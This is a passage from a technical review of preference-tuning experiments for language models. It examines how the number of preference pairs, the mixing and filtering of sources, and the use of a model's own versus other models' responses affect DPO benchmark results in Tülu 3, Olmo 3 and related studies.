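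The larger versions of UltraFeedback also have weaker chosen responses on average. With one pair per prompt, the chosen response is always the top-rated one. If all six pairs of the four responses are used, the top-rated response is chosen in three pairs, the second-best in two and the third-best in one. For example, if the four ratings are 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2, the average rating of the chosen response drops from 4.5 to 4.25. In half of the pairs, the chosen response is not the best one available, which could cancel out some of the benefit of the extra comparisons.

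Lambert and colleagues also compared two datasets of the same size, one with 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in SFT and one with prompts from the same sources that they had left out of SFT. The unused prompts gave slightly higher scores. Longer training can't explain this difference, so it is cleaner evidence for the value of new prompts than the size curve is. However, the best mix they found combined used and unused prompts.

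New prompts did not help every mix. Lambert and colleagues made preference pairs from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. SFT had used some of these prompts but not others. Adding the pairs made from unused prompts to a mix of three other sources raised the average from 61.59 to 61.76, but adding them to the best mix in the same set of tests lowered it from 62.27 to 61.55. Both changes may be noise, because the published table lists the ingredients of that best mix a second time with an average of 61.25, about a point lower.

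The final datasets have 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model, with 251,519 pairs in common. The 8B dataset adds 19,890 pairs that target precise instruction-following, and the 70B dataset adds 82,783 pairs on unused WildChat prompts. Lambert and colleagues picked each mix for its average score and its results on particular skills, so the totals reflect which sources they kept, not a search for the best dataset size.

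These large mixes beat UltraFeedback alone by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. The 8B mix has roughly four times as many pairs as UltraFeedback, but it also has newer responses and different prompts. Lambert and colleagues found that regenerating the responses in existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, raised scores by itself, so size probably accounts for less than 1.8 points of the gain at 8B. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the gain is larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70B model they were training.

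### The peak in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of the model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. They made these pairs with a large and a small model, as they had for the reasoning version. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs made no difference or lowered the scores. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to drop. Early experiments with pairs labelled by an LLM judge showed similar trends.

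Preference tuning has a large effect on all three benchmarks, so it matters where the peaks are. The full DPO stage raised the final 7B Instruct model's scores from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval 2, from 18.0 to 28.4 on ZebraLogic and from 6.7 to 23.5 on AIME 2024.

AIME scores may have kept rising with more pairs partly because the model's answers kept getting longer. In a fifth of the pairs from the large and small models, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Training on such pairs teaches a model to write longer answers, which give it more room to work through a competition problem. When Ettinger and colleagues limited this difference in length, scores on AIME and MATH fell.

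This is why the team treated dataset size as a hyperparameter and chose it by trial. They kept the proportions of subjects fixed and used their development benchmarks to compare checkpoints trained with different dataset sizes and learning rates. They also read sample responses and checked their length. The table compares the sizes they chose with those of Tülu 3. Every run made one pass through its pairs in batches of 128.

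| Model | Pairs | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 271,409 | 2,120 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tülu 3 70B | 334,302 | 2,612 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 259,922 | 2,031 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 150,000 | 1,172 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 200,000 | 1,563 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The final Instruct dataset has more than two and a half times the 100,000 pairs at which AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic peaked, and is almost as large as the dataset for the 8B Tülu 3 model. It also includes judge-labelled pairs and multi-turn conversations, and the team chose it for its results across many benchmarks. The peak at 100,000 pairs therefore applies to two benchmarks and one kind of pair.

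### Whether the two results conflict

The results agree that more pairs help up to about 100,000 pairs, but they conflict for larger datasets, where the two experiments have little in common. Lambert and colleagues started from a Llama model and used a judge to label responses from many models. Ettinger and colleagues started from their own base model and picked the chosen response by the size of the model that wrote it. Of Olmo 3's three example benchmarks, AlpacaEval is the only one that both teams used to guide their choices, because AIME and ZebraLogic were not among the development benchmarks for Tülu 3. AlpacaEval scores also slipped in Tülu 3 when Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback without adding prompts.

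The way pairs are made could cause benchmark results to level off at a smaller dataset size. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that when the same two models write every pair, any difference in their styles predicts the label, however large the dataset is. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that prefers bullet points, and guesses when both or neither response has them, picks the chosen response 75% of the time. The rule is equally accurate on 10,000 pairs and on a million, so adding more pairs of this kind doesn't discourage the model being trained from learning it. In a dataset with many writers, the response with bullet points is more likely to be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others.

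The number of pairs at which results plateau could also depend on the starting model, because a model that already solves most of the problems in a dataset has less to learn from more examples of them. Neither team trained the other's model on its own pairs, so neither directly tested whether the results conflict. The existing results are compatible, and the simplest explanation is that the useful number of pairs depends on the benchmark and on how the pairs were made.

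### Separating new pairs from longer training

Because both recipes make a single pass over the data, more pairs also mean more updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises over the first tenth of the run and then falls linearly to zero, whatever the run's length. If the peak learning rate stays the same, doubling the dataset doubles the sum of the learning rates over all the updates.

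A checkpoint saved partway through a long run is therefore also no substitute for a short run. After 100,000 pairs of a 260,000-pair run, the learning rate is still at 68% of its peak, whereas at the end of a 100,000-pair run it has reached zero and the model's weights have had time to settle.

The length of training also has a large effect. Lambert and colleagues trained an early SFT checkpoint, which averaged 55.7, on UltraFeedback with the length-normalised DPO loss. One pass raised the average to 57.3. Three passes at the same peak learning rate lowered it to 53.4, which is worse than no preference tuning. Both runs used the same pairs, so the 3.9-point difference came entirely from training longer. That difference is more than twice the advantage that the final 8B mix had over UltraFeedback.

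A loss of that size makes the flat result on repeated prompts harder to interpret. With one pass and a constant batch size, 383,000 pairs require six times as many updates as 64,000. The flat average could mean that the extra comparisons were useless, or that the longer training cancelled out their benefit. In batches of 128, however, the larger run would have about 3,000 updates, which may be too few for serious over-optimisation.

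The same problem affects Olmo 3's peak. The pairs beyond the first 100,000 came from the same source as the earlier ones, so there is no obvious reason for them to be worse. Over-optimisation is a more natural explanation, and Ettinger and colleagues interpret the result this way. If they are right, the peak indicates how long to train at a given learning rate. A developer with 260,000 pairs might do better to keep them all and lower the learning rate than to discard 160,000.

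An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the number of distinct pairs and the number of updates independently. The table shows a small version with batches of 128. Each cell gives the number of passes through the data.

| Distinct pairs | 781 updates | 1,563 updates | 3,125 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 200,000 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 400,000 | – | – | 1 |

Models in the same column get the same number of updates on the same learning-rate schedule and differ only in the number of distinct pairs. Models in the same row train on the same pairs but for different numbers of updates. An experiment that makes one pass over each dataset uses only the three cells marked 1, which run diagonally across the table, so the number of pairs and the length of training increase together. Suppose one pass over 200,000 pairs scores 1 point higher than one pass over 100,000, but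 only 0.2 points higher than two passes over 100,000. Then 0.8 points of the gain came from longer training, which requires no new data.

The smaller datasets would have to be random samples of the larger ones, so that their subjects and quality matched. The experimenters would need to run the grid twice, once adding new prompts and once adding new responses to old prompts, because the Tülu 3 results suggest that the two have different effects. They would also need several runs per cell to measure the noise, and separate results for each benchmark, because an average could hide a peak like Olmo 3's.

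Experiments that compare dataset sizes also need to tune the learning rate for each size, because a single rate can favour one size over another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on Olmo 3's Instruct pairs and, separately, on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. A run took about 2,000 updates on the Olmo 3 pairs and about 480 on UltraFeedback. For models with 4 billion parameters or more, the best learning rate differed between the two datasets, and on UltraFeedback it was the highest rate tried there. A shorter run might well need larger updates to get equally far, but the datasets differ in many other ways and the study trained only one model per setting.

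Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used supervised training to teach GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. They matched their runs by training time, but two of the runs also had the same number of updates, about 4,400. One made two passes over 283,000 examples and the other made 20 passes over 28,300. With ten times as many distinct examples, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2 instead of about 82.9. These examples had correct labels and the task was narrow, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in preference tuning, but a similar comparison with preference pairs would be easy to run.

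### Smaller experiments

Feng and Yang also repeated prompts in a very small preference dataset. They gave GPT-2 the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and trained it to prefer Shakespeare's continuation to one of its own. They used half of the sonnets for SFT and made 65 preference pairs from the other half. To enlarge the dataset, they used up to five of the model's continuations for each sonnet as rejected responses, which made 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts.

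Feng and Yang scored the results with chrF, which measures how closely the characters of a text match those of the original on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 41.46 after SFT to 41.74 with 65 pairs, but never rose above 41.46 with 325. They blame the lack of improvement on the narrow set of prompts, which recurred repeatedly in training with slightly different rejected continuations.

The number of updates does not explain the failure. In batches of eight, one pass over 325 pairs takes 41 updates, and the model trained on 65 pairs had reached its best score after four passes, or about 36 updates. But the smaller dataset used the worst suitable continuation of each sonnet as the rejected response, so any others that Feng and Yang added were closer in quality to the chosen one. The differences in score are also tiny. When they generated text from one SFT checkpoint with 20 random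 seeds, the standard deviation of the score was 0.28, equal to the entire gain from the 65 pairs. Their loss also leaves out the reference model, so it is not quite DPO. The result agrees with the UltraFeedback experiment in Tülu 3 but supports it only weakly.

In a larger experiment, two measures responded differently to the same pairs. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user argues against it, and whether it gives up a wrong answer when the user corrects it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on simulated arguments. One dataset rewarded only correct first answers and resistance to misleading arguments. They trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it, with one pass each time. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of professional knowledge, after three rounds of argument.

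| Pairs | Correct answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Accuracy before any argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 98.7 | 37.4 |
| 5,404 | 72.1 | 92.3 | 37.1 |
| 10,764 | 24.2 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| 16,124 | 11.5 | 27.6 | 36.3 |
| 21,441 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| 25,610 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 36.5 |

The diminishing returns that Tan and colleagues describe appear only in the larger datasets. The steepest improvement came between 5,404 and 10,764 pairs, so a developer who stopped at 5,404 would have underestimated the value of more data. Adding the last 9,486 pairs to the first 16,124 made the model only 4.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer, while the rate at which it accepted valid corrections fell by another 13.2 points. Whether those last pairs improved the model depends on which of these behaviors a developer cares about, much as the best size for Olmo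 3 depended on the benchmark.

A second dataset rewarded the model both for resisting misleading arguments and for accepting valid corrections. Its subsets ranged from 10,234 pairs to the full 48,332. The effect on knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro was modest at every size. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell to 84.3% with the smallest subset and 74.0% with 30,530 pairs, then barely changed. On SALAD-Bench, which has multiple-choice questions about safety, the smallest subset cut the share from 94.2% to 24.6%, and the full dataset cut it to 14.0%.

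Every question in this second dataset supplied 43 pairs, so subsets with more pairs also had more questions, from 236 to 1,122. The number of updates also rose, from about 1,300 to about 6,000. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any argument stayed within 1.6 points of its starting value for every subset of both datasets.

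## Experiments that select or mix pairs instead of adding them

A preference dataset can contain pairs that teach the model nothing or make it worse, so removing pairs might raise benchmark scores more than collecting new ones. Before the large open mixes appeared, Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and concluded that better preference data helped more than the better algorithm did. According to *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), their study found that synthetic datasets beat human-labelled ones, and that datasets with separate ratings for several aspects of a response beat those with a single overall label. UltraFeedback has both properties. Because the study compared whole datasets, it can't show whether a good dataset would be better still without its worst pairs.

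### Mixing sources in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

To build the 8B mix, Lambert and colleagues started with pairs on prompts from the SFT mixture, added other sources in different combinations, and trained a model on each mix. The models' average scores ranged from 60.84 to 62.27. The table also lists 60.54 for an entry with no sources marked, which the paper doesn't explain. That entry may be the SFT checkpoint without preference tuning, or it may be the SFT prompts alone, since every other mix includes them. In the second case, the best combination of extra sources added 1.7 points. But the two entries for the best mix are a point apart, so most of these mixes can't be reliably ranked.

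Adding pairs on a subject often failed to improve scores on that subject. Lambert and colleagues made three sets of pairs, for instruction-following, mathematics and code, from "persona" prompts, which a language model writes to fit descriptions of imaginary people. The instruction-following set improved both its target benchmark and the average score, but the other two did not improve their targets and slightly lowered the average. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that adding code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks. They also got better results from mixes designed by hand than from sampling prompts almost uniformly.

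Code pairs can help, though. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset whose rejected responses are working code with bugs inserted. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, compared with 67.2 for the whole Tülu 3 mix. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. In the successful persona set, the rejected responses similarly break a known constraint. These results suggest that pairs teach a skill when that skill is what separates the two responses. If a judge prefers one program for its clearer commentary, the pair does little to teach the model to write correct code.

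Lambert and colleagues also used a program to select pairs whose chosen response met the constraints added to the prompt. It kept about 26,000 of more than 66,000 pairs. In the rest, about three in five, even the chosen response violated a constraint. Adding the verified pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average score, and the team used the unverified version in the final mix.

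Writing new responses for UltraFeedback worked better, and regenerated versions of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref also beat the originals. Lambert and colleagues replaced the labels too, but the new responses probably mattered more than the change of judge. When five LLM judges labelled responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.

### UltraMix

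Djuhera and colleagues examined individual pairs in five open datasets with about 440,000 pairs in total. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt by subject, difficulty and quality, and a smaller reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses. In four of the datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs.

Their simplest experiment removed the pairs where FsfairX disagreed with the label. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks. Before preference tuning, the Llama model averaged 50.09 and the Qwen model 56.55.

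| Dataset | Approximate pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B mix | 273,000 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,000 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |

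The filter raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten comparisons. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a smaller set can beat a larger one, because each filtered set is a subset of the original. The largest dataset scored highest, but size was a poor predictor of score among the rest. The ORPO mix has fewer pairs than either UltraFeedback or the code dataset, yet it scored higher than both.

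Djuhera and colleagues built a dataset, UltraMix, by pooling all five sources and combining several filters. They kept pairs if the prompt was good or excellent and not very easy, and if FsfairX scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Within each dataset, they then dropped the quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, or the lowest 80% for the code dataset. Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs.

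This first version averaged 54.16 on Llama, barely above the full Tülu 3 mix and below the Tülu 3 mix with the simple filter. It did worse than the full mix on code and IFEval, so the team added 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and code. They then added 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality for these. The final 190,000 pairs averaged 56.04 on Llama and 62.05 on Qwen, which is 2.1 and 2.5 points more than the full Tülu 3 mix, with 30% fewer pairs. On six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was 1.1 to 1.9 points.

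The last step in building UltraMix added a net 3,000 pairs, and the Llama score rose by 0.7 points. The published shares of each source imply that this step removed about 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added about 12,000 from the Tülu 3 mix, perhaps because another round of removing duplicates swapped one for the other. The gain therefore can't be attributed solely to adding 3,000 pairs.

The gains also varied by model and benchmark. On MATH, UltraMix beat the full Tülu 3 mix by 6.4 points with Qwen but only 0.9 with Llama. Llama's largest gain was 6.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. Lambert and colleagues had removed those prompts from their version of UltraFeedback, so UltraMix may have put some test questions back. That can't explain most of the gain, because applying the simple filter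 to the Tülu 3 mix alone raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.5 points.

One ablation suggests that pooling preference datasets can lower benchmark scores. When Djuhera and colleagues applied only the FsfairX agreement filter to the pooled data, the Llama average was 51.74, compared with 54.94 for the same filter on the Tülu 3 mix alone. Adding filtered pairs from four more datasets therefore lowered the average by about three points, and the MATH score fell from 22.8 to 13.8. Quality filtering alone did better on the pool, at 53.29, but was still below the unfiltered Tülu 3 mix.

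Djuhera and colleagues also tested whether a wide quality gap is a good criterion for selecting pairs. On HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, they kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in reward, and the Llama average fell from 51.53 to 50.45. Keeping every pair where FsfairX agreed with the label raised it to 52.25. The two subsets probably differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion. Still, it fits the conclusion of Pan and colleagues that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response, since a wide gap can come from a terrible rejected response as easily as from an excellent chosen one.

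### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

FsfairX gives a pair the same scores whichever model is in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that selection should depend on the model, because a pair that helps one model can harm another. They measure a pair's value with an influence function, which estimates how training on it would change the loss on a separate validation set:

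influence(d) ≈ ∇L_val · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the DPO loss on pair d, the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest. ∇L_val is the average gradient over the validation pairs. For example, in a model with two weights, a validation gradient of (1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.01, a pair with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 4, and a simple gradient step on it lowers the validation loss by about 0.04. A pair with gradient (−1, −1) has an influence of −3, and a step on it raises the loss by about 0.03. Both gradients depend on the current weights, so a pair's influence differs between models and changes during training.

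Zhang and colleagues found that training on pairs with mid-range influence scores worked better than training on those with the highest. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third, using two small models. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss on held-out pairs. The lowest third raised it, and the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, as the model overfitted to a narrow group of pairs. The researchers attribute this to errors in the validation labels, which make extreme scores unreliable. But even an unreliable ranking should put better pairs nearer the top on average, so the evidence for choosing the middle third is mainly the experiment itself, which had only 300 test pairs.

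Computing the influence of those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two quantities that take five minutes to compute. The first is the pair's DPO margin under the current model. The second is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both.

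They applied it to 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs and kept 52% to 64% of them, depending on the model. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates against each model's own SFT checkpoint, with Qwen3 32B as the judge.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.41 | 63.85 |
| Random 64% | 75.93 | 64.12 |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.09 | 63.81 |
| 64% selected by an external reward model | 83.76 | 69.35 |
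| 64% selected by LossDiff-IRM | 87.08 | 71.52 |
| The 36% that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.15 | 58.33 |

The random subset is a control with the same number of pairs as the selected one, so the difference between their results comes from which pairs the method kept, not from a shorter run. Averaged over four benchmarks, LossDiff-IRM beat training on all pairs by 8.8 points for Llama and 6.9 for Qwen. All four benchmarks use an LLM judge, so the study provides no evidence about mathematics or precise instruction-following.

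Dataset size alone had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the 12,227 validation pairs alone, and on the training and validation pairs together. Of the three sets, the 48,908 training pairs gave the best AlpacaEval result with Llama, and the validation pairs gave the best result with Qwen.

The results only partly support the claim that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. Selecting by GPT-4's scores gives every model the same pairs, and it helped Llama but not Qwen. LossDiff-IRM's selections also overlapped more for models of the same family. However, the external reward model also selected the same pairs for both models, and on AlpacaEval it achieved roughly 60% of LossDiff-IRM's gain for Llama and 70% for Qwen, so much of a pair's value seems to be common to both. The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better.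 A more direct test would be to train Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama, and Llama on those selected for Qwen.

Researchers also disagree about which margins to favour. LossDiff-IRM discards pairs at both extremes, whereas *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects difficult pairs, those with a small margin. In its experiments, reward models trained on the selected tenth of the data beat those trained on all of it in more than 67.5% of comparisons. DPO models trained on the selected pairs won in 88% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. These percentages count a narrow win the same as a large one.

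### Information from the selector and unequal tuning

Selecting pairs with a reward model adds information to the dataset. FsfairX was trained on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and its scores provide a second check on every label. Training on the full dataset doesn't use these scores. A fairer comparison would use them to swap the chosen and rejected responses wherever the rejected one scored higher, and then train on all the pairs. If that worked as well as removing those pairs, the benefit would come from better labels rather than from a smaller dataset.

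LossDiff-IRM has a similar advantage because it uses 12,227 validation pairs that the full-data run lacks. But the researchers found that adding those pairs directly to the training data did not help, which removes most of the objection.

Tuning is a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs for their selection but used fixed settings for the run on all pairs. Djuhera and colleagues revised UltraMix twice after seeing its benchmark results, and reported the final version on the same benchmarks. Results from the six additional models are a partial check, since the revisions were based on results from Llama and Qwen. But training took about 1,480 updates on UltraMix and 2,130 on the Tülu 3 mix, and the comparison did not include a random subset of 190,000 pairs. If the shorter run was an advantage, it could have helped all eight models.

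In tests on the 70B Tülu 3 model, the learning rate determined which of two preference mixes scored higher. Lambert and colleagues compared the mixes at two learning rates, using an older SFT checkpoint. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the first mix averaged 72.74 and the second 71.14. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the first averaged 71.17 and the second 74.35. The second mix became the final 70B dataset.

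## Experiments that compare the model's own responses with other models' responses

A developer can also keep the prompts of a preference dataset and replace the responses. The simplest way is to have the SFT model answer every prompt before DPO begins and to label its answers once. Pan and colleagues call this a practical compromise, because methods that sample throughout training need a judge or reward model for the whole run.

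Replacing other models' responses with the model's own changes the quality gap within each pair, and usually the responses' quality and length too. Each of these can affect benchmark scores on its own, so a gain can be attributed to the source of the responses only if all three stay the same. The main comparisons from 2024 to 2026 used the same prompts and loss for both sources, but none also kept the quality gap, quality and length the same.

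### One response per pair in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues made three preference datasets from one set of prompts in the SFT mixture. The first was purely off-policy, containing only other models' responses. The second was strictly on-policy in their sense, meaning that one response in every pair came from the 8B SFT model. The third combined pairs of both kinds so that each model contributed an equal share of the responses. Including the SFT model's responses led to a higher average benchmark score than using only off-policy data.

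Even in the "strictly on-policy" dataset, half the text came from other models, so the experiment tests whether the policy's responses are worth including but doesn't test training on them alone.

The experiment also didn't hold the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses fixed. The other models included larger and proprietary ones, so the 8B model probably supplied most of the rejected responses. Pairing a weak response with a strong one gives a wider gap than pairing two strong ones, and the wider gap could have raised the scores regardless of which model produced the weak response. Lambert and colleagues didn't match the lengths of the responses either.

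Only 19,444 pairs in Tülu 3's final 8B mix, about 7%, are labeled on-policy. The SFT model wrote one response in each of these pairs, so it wrote less than 4% of all responses in the dataset. This makes Tülu 3 a weak precedent for training mostly on the policy's own text.

### Why a model's own responses might help

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave an explanation that later studies often cite. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and because probabilities sum to one, the probability removed from a rejected response moves to other responses. The amount that can move depends on how often the policy gives the rejected response.

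Suppose an SFT model answers a prompt with mistake A 60% of the time and with mistake B, which is typical of some other model, 0.1% of the time. Training cuts the probability of the rejected response to a tenth of its original value. If the rejected response is A, 54 percentage points of probability shift to other answers. If it is B, only 0.09 points shift. The example exaggerates the difference, because training the model to avoid B may also make similar mistakes of its own less likely. But it shows why training on a dataset of other models' errors could leave most of the model's own common mistakes in place.

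Tajwar and colleagues also predicted that fresh samples help when the SFT model rarely gives the best responses, because training then has to shift a lot of probability toward them. They expected the source of the responses to matter little if the SFT model already gives good responses often.

The first test of this used a toy problem with ten-token responses whose exact rewards are known. With a fixed budget of samples, policies learned faster from small batches drawn often than from large batches drawn rarely. The difference was much smaller when the reward peaked at responses that were already common.

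They then trained language models on artificial goals. Fresher samples worked better when the goal was to write the shortest possible response, but made almost no difference when the goal was to stay close to the dataset's average length of 203 tokens. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions, fresher samples again led to a higher gold reward.

These experiments support the mechanism more than they support one-round collection. The methods that drew new samples throughout training were reinforcement learning and related algorithms, not DPO. The "off-policy" samples came from slightly older versions of the same policy, so they differed from the on-policy samples far less than GPT-4's responses differ from an 8B model's. Some staleness also did no harm, since PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch of samples as with one.

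### Changing only the source in DPO

Many earlier comparisons changed the algorithm along with the data, for example by testing PPO on the policy's own samples against DPO on a fixed dataset. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO for every run, starting from either the 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each run made one pass over the same number of pairs, with prompts from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. Some runs used the datasets' original responses, some used samples from the starting model, and others drew half of their pairs from each source. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs.

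| Starting model and prompts | AlpacaEval 2, others' responses | AlpacaEval 2, own | AlpacaEval 2, half each | Average of 8, others' responses | Average of 8, own | Average of 8, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 | 60.02 | 59.70 | 61.14 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 | 59.94 | 60.21 | 61.22 |
| Llama Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 | 61.67 | 62.09 | 63.06 |
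| Llama Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 | 61.54 | 61.77 | 62.12 |

The source of the responses made almost no difference by itself. Training on the model's own responses and training on other models' responses gave scores within a point of each other in all eight comparisons. The model's own responses gave the higher score in six, which is at best weak evidence that they are better.

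In Li and Khashabi's experiments, mixing the model's own responses with other models' responses always gave better results than using either source alone. They report an average gain of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that figure matches only the Tülu 3 results in their table. The same calculation for Llama Instruct gives 3.0 points. When they varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, an even split was best for both models.

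They suggest that other models' text adds variety, since a single model tends to open its answers in the same way. But trying to get more variety from a single model lowered the AlpacaEval score, whether by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often, or by prompting it for a different answer each time.

The gain from mixing may also be partly due to higher-quality responses. The reward model gave the mixed data an average score of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for the Llama model's own samples at a temperature of 1. The main runs used a temperature of 0.7, so the difference in those runs may be smaller.

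Li and Khashabi also split the AlpacaEval prompts by subject. With Llama Instruct on UltraFeedback, training on the model's own responses gave a higher win rate than training on other models' responses on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points). Other models' responses gave a higher win rate on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and recommendations (by 3.3 points). The paper concludes that on-policy data suits tasks with a right answer.

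That conclusion needs a better test. A judge model decided these wins, and the eight other benchmarks include none for mathematics or coding. Each subject also covers only a fraction of the 805 prompts. For example, a win rate of 30% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of more than six points. To rule out length as the cause, Li and Khashabi compared win rates at different output lengths and found no sign that the advantage of using the model's own responses grew with longer answers. But they checked only the trained models' outputs, and didn't match the training pairs on response length, response quality, or the difference in quality within each pair.

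The order of on-policy and off-policy pairs may matter as well as their proportions. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* includes runs that train on the policy's own pairs first and then on other models' pairs. These runs still had the problems of off-policy training, and the paper attributes this to their ending on off-policy data.

### Stronger and weaker outside writers

Li and Khashabi may have found a near-tie because UltraFeedback's responses come from a mix of models. *InCo-DPO* (2025) instead compared a model's own responses with those of a single, much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

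Training Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model without further instruction tuning, on Qwen's responses gave a significantly higher length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 than training it on its own responses. Qwen's responses also had markedly higher rewards, and the paper suggests that this difference in quality explains the result. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which their developers had already tuned thoroughly, scored lower when trained on off-policy data than when trained on their own responses.

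The two tuned models did better when trained on their own responses, even though the outside responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and were probably of higher quality. This makes the result stronger evidence for on-policy data. But a strong model's answers to one prompt may all be good, which would leave a narrow gap between chosen and rejected responses, and *InCo-DPO* didn't equalise that gap. The contrast with Mistral-Base also fits the coverage theory, in which outside responses help most when the policy seldom generates good ones itself.

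In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the outside model is weaker than the policy. They translated 20,000 English prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data into six other European languages. The policy, the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B, wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and an English-trained reward model scored them. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one closest to two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a model a third of the size, and trained EuroLLM on the resulting pairs.

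EuroLLM was trained either on one language at a time or on all seven together, which makes 14 settings. The table shows how much training changed the model's average on EuroEval, a set of tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and language understanding.

| Language | One language: own responses | One language: aya-3B's | All languages: own responses | All languages: aya-3B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
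| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

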